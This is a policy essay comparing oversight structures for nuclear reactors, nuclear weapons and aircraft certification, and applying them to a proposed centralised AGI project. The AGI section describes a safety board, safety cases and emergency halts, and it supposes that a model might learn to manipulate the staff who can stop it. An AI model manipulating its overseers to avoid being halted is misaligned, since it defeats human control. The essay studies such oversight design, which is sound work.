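The programme reports that in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation and 160 million miles at sea, it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. Two nuclear submarines sank with all hands, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. Thresher's reactor probably shut down while the crew was dealing with flooding, which left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. A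 count of reactor accidents leaves out shutdowns like this, even when they contribute to a disaster. The programme later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster, and the Navy created a separate safety certification for submarine hulls.

The record is excellent, but it is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. Large commercial plants in the United States have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in a little under 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 5,000, the Navy would have expected

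7,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.4 accidents,

and its chance of having none would have been *e*<sup>−1.4</sup>, or about one in four. Good luck could therefore account for the difference in meltdowns. The two kinds of reactor also differ, since naval reactors are smaller but have to survive rapid changes of power and possible battle damage.

Structure is only one possible explanation for the record. The Navy is a military customer, willing to pay for reliability, and Rickover could delay a ship without losing business to a commercial rival. These advantages helped but were evidently not enough, since the Soviet navy had them too and its submarines suffered several serious reactor accidents. A cooling failure on K-19 in 1961 fatally irradiated members of the crew, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985 killed ten men. The US Army also developed small reactors with the AEC, and one of them,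 SL-1 in Idaho, exploded in January 1961 after an operator pulled its central control rod out too far, killing three men.

Rickover's influence is harder to separate from that of the structure, because he built it around himself. He set the standards, chose the officers and was willing to reject equipment that a supplier thought good enough. The record has continued for more than forty years since he left, which suggests that the training and rules can work without him. But his first successors had worked under him, so the early part of that period is weak evidence of that.

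Rickover's authority over the whole life cycle probably explains why he could be both promoter and overseer without neglecting safety. The previous section suggested that a combined agency neglects checking when the people it answers to reward only output, but Rickover had his own reasons to check. He expected to still be in charge when the results of a bad decision appeared, and a serious accident could have closed foreign ports to nuclear ships and ended his programme, so his share *s* in the earlier formula was high. A director with the same powers who could release a product, collect a bonus and leave would not have the same reason to be careful.

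### The Atomic Development Authority

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan to give an international body a similar monopoly. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, had written most of it. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium supplies and operate the plants that could make bomb material, while nations ran less dangerous facilities under licence.

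The consultants did not believe that inspection alone would work. Inspectors who only watched national programmes would know less than the engineers they watched, and would have to guess whether a legal plant had an illegal purpose. An authority that did the dangerous work itself would attract capable scientists and keep up with the field. Its monopoly would also make violations easier to recognise, since any nation mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

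Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

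Hatz reviews two explanations for why the plan for an Atomic Development Authority failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame rising Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, political manoeuvring in Washington and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The explanations are compatible, and both concern who would control the authority during the transition. Rickover's successors answer to a president and a Congress that can settle disputes between the Navy and the Department of Energy. Although the plan was technically sensible, rival states had no common superior to settle disputes over the Atomic Development Authority.

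### Proposals for a centralised AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what safeguards the United States would need if its government took control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Her main safeguard is a board that could refuse to let the project train a model.

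The board would be civilian-led, with technical experts as full members. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee, whose physicists only advised. Her closest model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation. By law, they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may come from one party. That board can inspect plants and require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. Congress would have to give the AI board the power to make binding decisions, which the nuclear board lacks.

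Before each major step, the project's engineers would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. The major steps would be starting the model's main training run, starting the further training that refines it, letting staff use it, and giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, while a simple majority could approve reversible changes, such as a new method of testing.

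Because the board would not be watching constantly, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated contact. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the longest from the board. The president could also order a halt. Separate teams would audit the project's safety practices and estimate the risk at each step. With these additions, the project would no longer be a pure single authority, since its managers could not begin training without the board's consent.

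The scheme has several limits, some of which Hastings-Woodhouse points out. She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to other officials, but admits that the two can't be sharply separated, since fear of China could affect how much risk the members accept. She also thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a board that kept to its standard would often have to refuse. She considers long pauses an acceptable result. But the president would appoint the board, and a president who had founded the project to win a race might not accept long pauses.

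Choosing experts would be difficult too. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. She would therefore select members who understand such risks. This is sensible, but critics could reasonably say that it favours people who already expect disaster. A board drawn only from people who build the models would be biased in the other direction.

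Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that a purely national project would be secure but would alarm other states and concentrate power at home, while companies face strong pressure to deploy quickly. Allies and firms would bring money, chips and skilled people. They would also expect explanations, and could withdraw if they didn't get them. But Belfield thinks the United States would probably make the final decisions and only consult its partners. Their influence would depend on how much the project needed them, and that need might decline once it had their chips and engineers.

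### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Many critics doubt that institutions for AI should borrow from nuclear history, partly because too many organisations develop the technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Groves could end work on the centrifuge by cancelling a contract, but if an AI project declined to train a model, a competitor might train it instead.

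Belfield replies that few organisations can work at the frontier, because training the largest models requires huge numbers of advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips each depend on one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers produce each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment that also has civilian uses. A government could therefore make access to chips conditional on obeying the central authority. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) presents the counter-argument that smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, that Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield's reply is persuasive for the largest training runs in the next few years, but much less so for models a little behind them. He accepts that his scheme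 would lose much of its point if chips stopped being the main constraint.

Copying is a more serious problem. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that software may be impossible to contain. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer has released a model openly, others can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. The naval programme can account for its reactors until the last compartment is buried. An AI authority could account for its chips in the same way, but not for a stolen or published model. Control over the whole life cycle would therefore depend on decisions made before training and before release, and on keeping the model files secure.

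Critics also say that AI is too general for one authority to oversee. A reactor can run without making fuel for bombs, but a model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a poisoner. AI is useful in hospitals, banks and schools, and no single office could understand all these uses. AI Frontiers therefore favours existing regulators and standards bodies for particular industries. This approach is right for most uses of AI, but a medical regulator has no authority over a training run that gives a model dangerous hacking abilities, because nobody has yet put the model to medical use. A single authority makes more sense for the design and security of a few frontier models than for everything people later do with them.

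Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That was a fair objection in 2023, but it is much weaker now in at least one field, because GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety policy. Hatz nevertheless warns against taking too much from the nuclear record, because it is a single history that nobody can rerun with a different institution. The naval programme and the Manhattan Project show that one office can manage a life cycle when it controls the whole activity, but no single office currently controls all of AI.

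### How a single authority fails

When one organisation controls the whole life cycle, its mistakes may go unnoticed. In December 1942 Bush's committee thought that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, though it admitted that it had almost no real information. Germany was far behind. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some of the project's scientists later regretted that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had, in their view, made them less cautious. She would therefore separate the people who assess foreign AI programmes from those building the American one, because the builders gain resources and freedom when an estimate is frightening. The naval reactor programme, which is famous for its high standards, has missed problems among its own staff. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors over cheating on qualification exams at its reactor training site in South Carolina.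 Investigators found that the cheating had probably begun in 2007.

Secrecy makes such errors last longer, because people who do not know about a project cannot question its assumptions. Belfield describes the Manhattan Project's funding as hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. This is too strong for Vice President Wallace, to whom Bush addressed his 1942 report, but Wallace's successor, Truman, learned the details only after becoming president. Secrecy also does not reliably protect a project. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that an AI project with similar security would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind. A government that centralised AI to gain time for safety work might gain less time than it expected and lose much of the outside criticism.

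A strong leader can build a careful organisation but can also become very hard to correct. Rickover stayed in charge for over thirty years, partly because allies in Congress protected him from superiors who wanted him gone. In 1985 the secretary of the navy censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for his programme. Nobody has shown that the gifts affected reactor safety, but they show that even a famously severe overseer can become too close to a supplier. His successors' eight-year term limits this danger, but it may also make a poor director hard to remove.

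With AI, the power that a single authority gains may be more dangerous than the accidents it prevents. Directing a naval reactor program gives a person little influence beyond the ships the reactors drive. The managers of the most capable AI would control something useful for surveillance, hacking, propaganda and war. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should prepare for emergencies including a coup by insiders, and suggests responding with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. But a faction that controlled the strongest models might know of those plans in advance. Before the project began, Congress would need to ensure that someone outside it controlled something it needed to proceed, such as the chips.

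## Requiring two or more parties to agree

The main example of a multi-party design is the American nuclear arsenal. A civilian agency designs and builds the warheads. The armed services specify what a weapon must do, supply the aircraft or missile that carries it, and keep the finished weapon. Each side controls something the other needs, so neither can finish the work alone. No party outside the Manhattan Project could block its work in this way.

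### From liaison committee to joint council

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of the bomb from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the president could direct the commission to deliver material to the armed forces. The act also created a Military Liaison Committee to represent the services. If the committee thought the AEC was harming their interests, it could complain to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could ask the president for a final decision. At first the AEC kept the finished weapons, but by the late 1960s the services had taken them over.

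The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Council*, a handbook chapter, describes the liaison committee in its later form. An assistant to the secretary of defense chaired it, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each sent two generals or admirals. The civilian agency attended only as an observer. The committee settled the Pentagon's position and passed it on, so it represented only the Pentagon and could not make decisions for both sides.

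The civilian agency paid for the warheads, which gave the services little reason to ask for cheaper ones. In 1984 most members of the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to make the Pentagon pay. Other senators feared that this would weaken civilian control, and in 1985 President Reagan appointed a task group under William Clark to study the question. The group found the relationship between the two departments generally sound, but it also found that no senior body represented both and that the liaison committee's staff had shrunk too far to weigh costs and priorities. Congress replaced the liaison committee with the Nuclear Weapons Council in November 1986.

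### Who sits on the Council and how it settles disputes

The Council began with two members from the Department of Defense and one from the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor in weapons work. It now has six members, five of them from Defense: the under secretaries for acquisition, research and policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the commander of Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces. The sixth runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and builds warheads.

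Under current law, the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council prepare the annual plan for the stockpile, approve NNSA's budget proposals and oversee the approval of trade-offs between a weapon's design, performance and cost (U.S. Code, *Nuclear Weapons Council*). Before Congress changed the law in December 2025, they only had to consider safety, security and control (U.S. Code, *Title 10*). They must now evaluate these matters and approve any adjustments needed. They also gained the power to review the armed services' plans and budgets, having previously reviewed only NNSA's (Liang 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*).

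The law contains almost no procedure for settling disputes. It mentions only one vote, in which a majority decides whether a matter is mainly the Energy Department's concern and the Energy member should therefore take the chair. The five Pentagon members can thus decide when the Energy member presides. According to the Department of Defense, junior committees usually work through a question before it reaches the Council, whose members then try to reach consensus but sometimes fail. A member who disagrees with the Council's assessment of a budget must explain why to Congress in writing, but the law has no similar rule for disagreements about safety.

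The civilian side would lose any vote, but it has other protections. The secretaries of both departments sign the annual stockpile plan before it goes to the president, and the services can't build warheads themselves. The directors of the three weapons laboratories also write yearly assessments of every type of warhead, and the secretaries must send these to the president unaltered.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes adding the Pentagon's advanced research agency and its AI office, either as full members or on a subcommittee. They would know more than the present members about the AI entering the systems around nuclear weapons, but full membership for both would give the Pentagon seven of the eight seats.

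### The phases of a warhead's life

A new warhead goes through numbered phases. The Council has the power to approve the two departments' work in every phase, but different people make the main decision in each one.

| Phase | Work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept study | Either department may start one, or both together |
| 2 | Feasibility study | The Council approves it, and the service and the laboratories carry it out |
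| 2A | Design definition and costs | Energy assigns the work to one laboratory team |
| 3 | Development engineering | Defense requests the weapon, Energy agrees to develop it, and the Council approves |
| 4 | Production engineering | Energy prepares its factories |
| 5 | First production | Energy builds the first units, and military reviewers judge them against the requirements |
| 6 | Quantity production and service | The president authorises production each year, and the services keep the weapons |
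| 7 | Retirement | The president approves the change to the stockpile, and Energy dismantles the weapons |

The early phases are the most competitive. Los Alamos and Livermore compete to design the warhead's nuclear parts, and each works with a third laboratory, Sandia, which engineers most of the other parts. After Phase 2 only one team remains. A group of project officers from both departments then follows the warhead for the rest of its life.

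Congress has now asked for a faster process. Liang reports that a new NNSA programme aims to produce a weapon's first unit within five years of starting, partly by reusing components and adopting "tailored risk-acceptance processes". The traditional period is 10 to 15 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Familiar components may make a reviewer's job easier, but a shorter schedule makes any objection more disruptive.

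### One chance in a million

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, sent the AEC limits on the chance of an accidental explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them. In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components set off a warhead must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. For each fire, crash or other accident, the limit is one in a million. If the ordinary explosive around the nuclear core goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

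By 1972 engineers at Sandia had a design that could meet the limit for accidents. They enclosed the parts that fire the warhead in a barrier against stray electricity. Two switches, known as strong links, bridge the barrier. One closes only on a coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. Tests and analysis suggested that an accident would defeat a single link less than once in a thousand times, so the chance of defeating both was below

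1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 is hot enough to make both fail, the true chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the warhead needs in order to fire and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the warhead before the strong links fail. Similarly, when two overseers must both approve a project, the second adds little protection if the same pressure would sway both.

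### The locks

The push for locks on nuclear weapons came from outside both departments. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its own expert staff and a legal right to know what the AEC was doing. Late in 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs, with little more than one American sentry to stop anyone from using them. Sandia had been working on coded locks, and the committee pressed the new Kennedy administration to fit them. Some officers worried that a lock might fail to open in a war. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in NATO's European forces.

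The committee continued to hear from the laboratories directly. Witnesses at one closed hearing included a vice president of Sandia and Agnew, who was by then director of Los Alamos (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology*, 1973). This let engineers reach Congress without first persuading the Pentagon. But the committee did not get locks everywhere. In 1990 the crew of a Navy missile submarine could still physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

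### The warning of 1974

A lock meant to stop a person from using a weapon may offer no protection in a fire. Most of the bombs that aircraft carried in the early 1970s were older than the strong links. Sandia's engineers found that intense heat could destroy insulation and let current reach circuits that were supposed to be dead. The Air Force nevertheless kept such weapons on fully fueled bombers that stood ready to take off.

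In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, signed a letter warning the general in charge of the AEC's weapons division about the danger. Signing it put his career at risk, but afterward senior officials in both departments could no longer claim that nobody had told them.

The remedy took much longer. The first bomb with strong links entered the stockpile in 1977, but work to modify the older weapons did not begin until 1984. The Clark task group called this delay distressing, because the technical means had been known since 1973. In 1988 a review led by Gordon Moe for the Energy Department concluded that attention to safety had waned. The SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, caused the most concern. A fire during an engine-start drill, or a collision with another aircraft beside the runway, might have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion.

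The dispute became public in May 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials had assured a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but that the three laboratory directors had undercut this assurance in their testimony. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers, more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter.

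The House of Representatives asked three physicists for an independent review, and Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) published part of their findings in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. Only 52 per cent of the stockpile had modern electrical protection, and only 25 per cent had *insensitive* explosive, which is very hard to set off by fire or impact. They commended the safety record, since no American weapon had ever produced a nuclear yield by accident and none had scattered plutonium since 1968, when bombers stopped flying on alert with weapons aboard. But they warned against complacency in a system that had been lucky as well as successful.

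### Why the remedy was slow

Shared authority helped to expose the problem. The military had written the standard that the Air Force's weapons failed. Sandia's engineers did not work for the Air Force, so they could examine the weapons and report what they found without risking their next posting.

Shared authority also made it easy to leave the repair to somebody else. The Energy Department would have had to pay for work on the warheads, and the programme for improving old weapons gave priority to building new ones. The Air Force would have had to give up part of its alert force. Both expected newer weapons to replace the old ones soon, so spending on the old ones looked wasteful. Suppose that a repair costs *C* and that each department values the removal of the danger at *b*. If

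*b* < *C* < 2*b*,

the repair is worth making, but neither department will pay for it alone. If the cost is $300 million and each department values the result at $200 million, the two together would gain $100 million. Each can still hold out for the other to pay the larger share, and the bombs remain on the aircraft in the meantime.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts many years of difficult relations between and within the military and civilian organisations, so the disagreements went beyond one letter or one missile. The National Security Archive's introduction to this history mentions the sensors that Sandia devised to keep a missile's arming circuits from closing before launch.

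Two departments shared responsibility for safety on paper, but people who answered to the service that would use the weapon did much of the checking. That service chaired both of the joint groups that examined the weapon's safety, and most of the members were its officers or civilian staff. Officers who delayed a weapon might hurt their chances of promotion. The Council set up its own safety committee in 1989, but appointed a one-star admiral to chair it, and some members were two-star officers who outranked the chair. On the civilian side, the Energy Department's senior weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years.

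Requiring agreement also has different effects before and after a weapon enters service. It can stop the two departments from building a doubtful new bomb, but it can also keep a dangerous old one in service, because the bomb stays there until both agree to withdraw it.

The three physicists recommended that teams with no members from the design team search each weapon for faults. In any dispute, the people who wanted a weapon would have to show that it was safe. An advisory committee would report directly to the two secretaries. The Energy member would chair the Council on all safety matters, though the law still leaves the choice of chair to a vote.

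The arsenal did become safer. In the mid-1990s, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament campaign group, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, in large part by retiring weapons. The end of the Cold War made those retirements much easier, so they are weak evidence of how well the Council settles disputes.

### Bargaining over safety

The two departments can also agree too readily. In 1983 they agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless a weapon's design or military purpose ruled it out. That same year they applied the exception to the W88, the warhead of the Navy's Trident II missile. Insensitive explosive has about two thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept slightly less powerful warheads, about 10 per cent less range, or seven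 warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials also thought that the safer explosive would add little protection, because crews handled the missiles at isolated bases.

By 1990 this judgement looked less sound. New three-dimensional computer models showed that accidental nuclear explosions were more likely for some warheads than the older two-dimensional models had suggested. The W88 also sits beside a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate, and a less dangerous fuel would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. According to the House Armed Services Committee, an explosion that scattered the plutonium from one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres. W88 production was just beginning, and the panel wanted an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile. The W88 remains in service with conventional explosive. The Navy may have been right to put range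 first in 1983, but the bargain was between a customer and a supplier, and the people who lived near the bases took no part in it.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy uses another kind of shared authority in SUBSAFE, the safety certification it created after losing USS Thresher and the 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that a shipyard had earlier tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 such joints, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and had found about 14 per cent of them substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints.

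SUBSAFE, which began before the end of 1963, covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Within those limits, three authorities have separate jobs:

- The *programme manager* runs the project and answers for its cost and schedule.
- The *technical authority* sets the engineering standards and decides which solutions are acceptable.
- The *safety authority* checks that the work meets the standards and that records of materials, tests and inspections prove it.

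The programme manager can choose the cheapest solution that the engineers accept, but can't overrule them to save a month. If the evidence is missing, the submarine does not receive its certificate for unrestricted diving. A disagreement therefore delays the submarine, which gives the manager who wants it at sea a strong reason to find the missing evidence.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years since. It has lost only one, USS Scorpion, in 1968, after postponing the work that Scorpion needed for full certification. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Luck could explain the naval reactors' record, but it isn't a plausible explanation for a difference this large. Other changes certainly helped, including better navigation and the replacement of older types of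 submarine, so not all of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE.

The separation was also weaker at the start than it is now. The Navy created an independent submarine safety and quality office only in 1985, after officials began to doubt that the original discipline had lasted. All three authorities still belong to the same naval command, whose head can settle disputes between them. By contrast, the departments of Defense and Energy have no common superior except the president, who can't spend much time on technical details such as the wiring of old bombs.

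### Why separate regulators may be harder to capture

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave an economic argument for dividing oversight. In their model, a legislature that wants to serve the public cannot see a firm's true costs, so it relies on regulators who may discover part of the truth. The regulators can hide evidence but not forge it, and the firm can offer them money or favours to keep quiet. The legislature prevents this collusion by rewarding an honest report at least as well as the firm would reward silence.

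A simplified example shows why separation can make honesty cheaper. Suppose that a firm has two damaging secrets. It gains 10 if both stay hidden, 4 if only one does, and nothing if both come out. A single regulator who knows both could sell silence for up to 10, so the legislature must offer 10 for the truth. Now let two regulators know one secret each. If each expects the other to report, one regulator's silence is worth only 4 to the firm. The legislature can then keep both honest for

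4 + 4 = 8.

The result depends on the numbers. If hiding one secret were worth 6 to the firm, keeping two regulators honest would cost 12, and a single regulator would be cheaper. The result also depends on the firm having to deal with each regulator separately. If it could bribe both together, it would pay 8 for silence worth 10. Regulators who meet every week and hope to work for the same company may be able to arrange such a deal without discussing it.

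Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The legislature must want the truth and be able to reward it, and each regulator must know something different. Oversight of nuclear weapons partly met these conditions while the Joint Committee was active, since Sandia understood the circuits, the services understood how crews handled the weapons, and some legislators wanted to hear from both. But Congress abolished the committee in 1977, three years after Fowler's letter. Nobody needed to bribe the two departments to delay, because both already wanted to spend their money on new weapons.

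In the model, the legislature acts on an honest report, but in 1974 the weapons stayed on alert after such a report arrived. A designer who divides authority therefore has to decide what happens when one party reports a danger and the other disagrees. One possible rule would withdraw the weapon a fixed period after the warning, perhaps six months, unless both parties sign a statement that it can safely stay in service. A named official would hold the money for repairs, so that neither party could wait for the other to pay. This rule would let either party disarm part of the force on weak evidence, so the president would need the power to overrule a withdrawal, giving Congress written reasons. Under the rule, the Air Force would have needed a signature from the civilian side, or from the president, to keep the SRAM-A on its alert bombers through the 1980s.

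## Granting separate permissions for design, production and use

The FAA issues separate certificates for an airliner's design, its factory and each finished aircraft, and an airline needs a further approval to fly the aircraft. A mistake missed at one stage may be caught at the next, and the FAA can withdraw one permission while leaving the others in force.

### The permissions

| Permission | Question for the FAA | Evidence | How the FAA can stop work |
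|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Does the design meet the safety rules? | Engineering data, inspections and tests | Refuse, suspend or revoke the certificate |
| Production certificate | Can the factory reproduce the design reliably? | The plant, its processes and its quality system | Limit output or suspend the certificate |
| Airworthiness certificate | Does this aircraft match the approved design? | Examination and tests of each finished aircraft | Withhold the certificate, or ground aircraft already flying |
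| Airline's approval | Can the airline fly and maintain it safely? | Pilot training, procedures and maintenance | Suspend the airline's certificate |

A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). A manufacturer that alters a certified design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then reviews mainly the changes. The Boeing 737 received its first type certificate in 1967 and about a dozen amended ones since. This avoids much repeated work, but it also lets an old design avoid some newer requirements. The FAA excused the latest 737 from carrying a crew-alerting system that has been common on newly certified airliners since 1982, because Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

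Some faults appear only after delivery. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures to the FAA, which looks for patterns. The agency can then issue an *airworthiness directive* requiring every operator of an aircraft type to inspect, repair or replace a part.

### Investigating accidents separately

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes after an accident, but the FAA decides whether to adopt them. In 1974, the same year it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress passed a law making the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

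If the NTSB also wrote the rules, its investigators would have to judge their own colleagues' work and weigh the cost of each proposal before making it. Companies that disliked a coming rule would have a reason to dispute the facts behind it. The NTSB can be blunt because it can only recommend changes, but this also means the FAA can agree with a finding and still take years to act. The law does at least require the secretary of transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days.

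### Why the FAA delegates

*Delegation* means letting a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. American aviation agencies have done this since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA set up its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises the company itself to run a unit of these employees. The law treats the employees as independent of the company that pays them when they act for the FAA.

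The FAA could hardly manage without delegating some checks to manufacturers' own employees. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40. A company's engineers also know its systems better than outside inspectors can. The FAA argues that delegating routine checks frees its own experts to study whatever is new or critical to safety.

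That is a good argument if the FAA can tell which checks are routine. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency relies on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The manufacturer can therefore influence how closely the FAA looks.

Delegates also work under commercial pressure. One who refuses to approve a system holds up colleagues and displeases the managers who decide promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegates, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unhappy delegates may have been more likely to reply, but because some feared reporting pressure, ordinary complaints would probably have understated the problem. Meanwhile, Congress had encouraged the FAA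 to delegate more.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly it without training in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so an FAA requirement could cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought them all.

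The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

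In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test, although at least four delegates knew of it. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", and a delegate agreed to the plan.

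In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if parts of the more powerful system failed. That June a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them and the delegate did not inform the FAA.

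The FAA had reserved the right to review MCAS itself. Late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had had the same trouble the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain left this remedy out of the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 aboard.

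The FAA could have grounded the MAX between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that an unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Most countries accept American approval of an American design, but each can bar an aircraft from its own airspace. Several foreign regulators could therefore stop the MAX from being used in their airspace, even though they had not blocked its design.

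Democratic majority staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's report, which also records allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) reached a compatible conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Delegates also broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. Following the existing rules more strictly would therefore not have been enough.

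### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system works and may fail if it can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also adopt *safety management systems*, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA must review its assumptions about how pilots react. The act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on delegates or to give them work unrelated to certification. Congress also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could.

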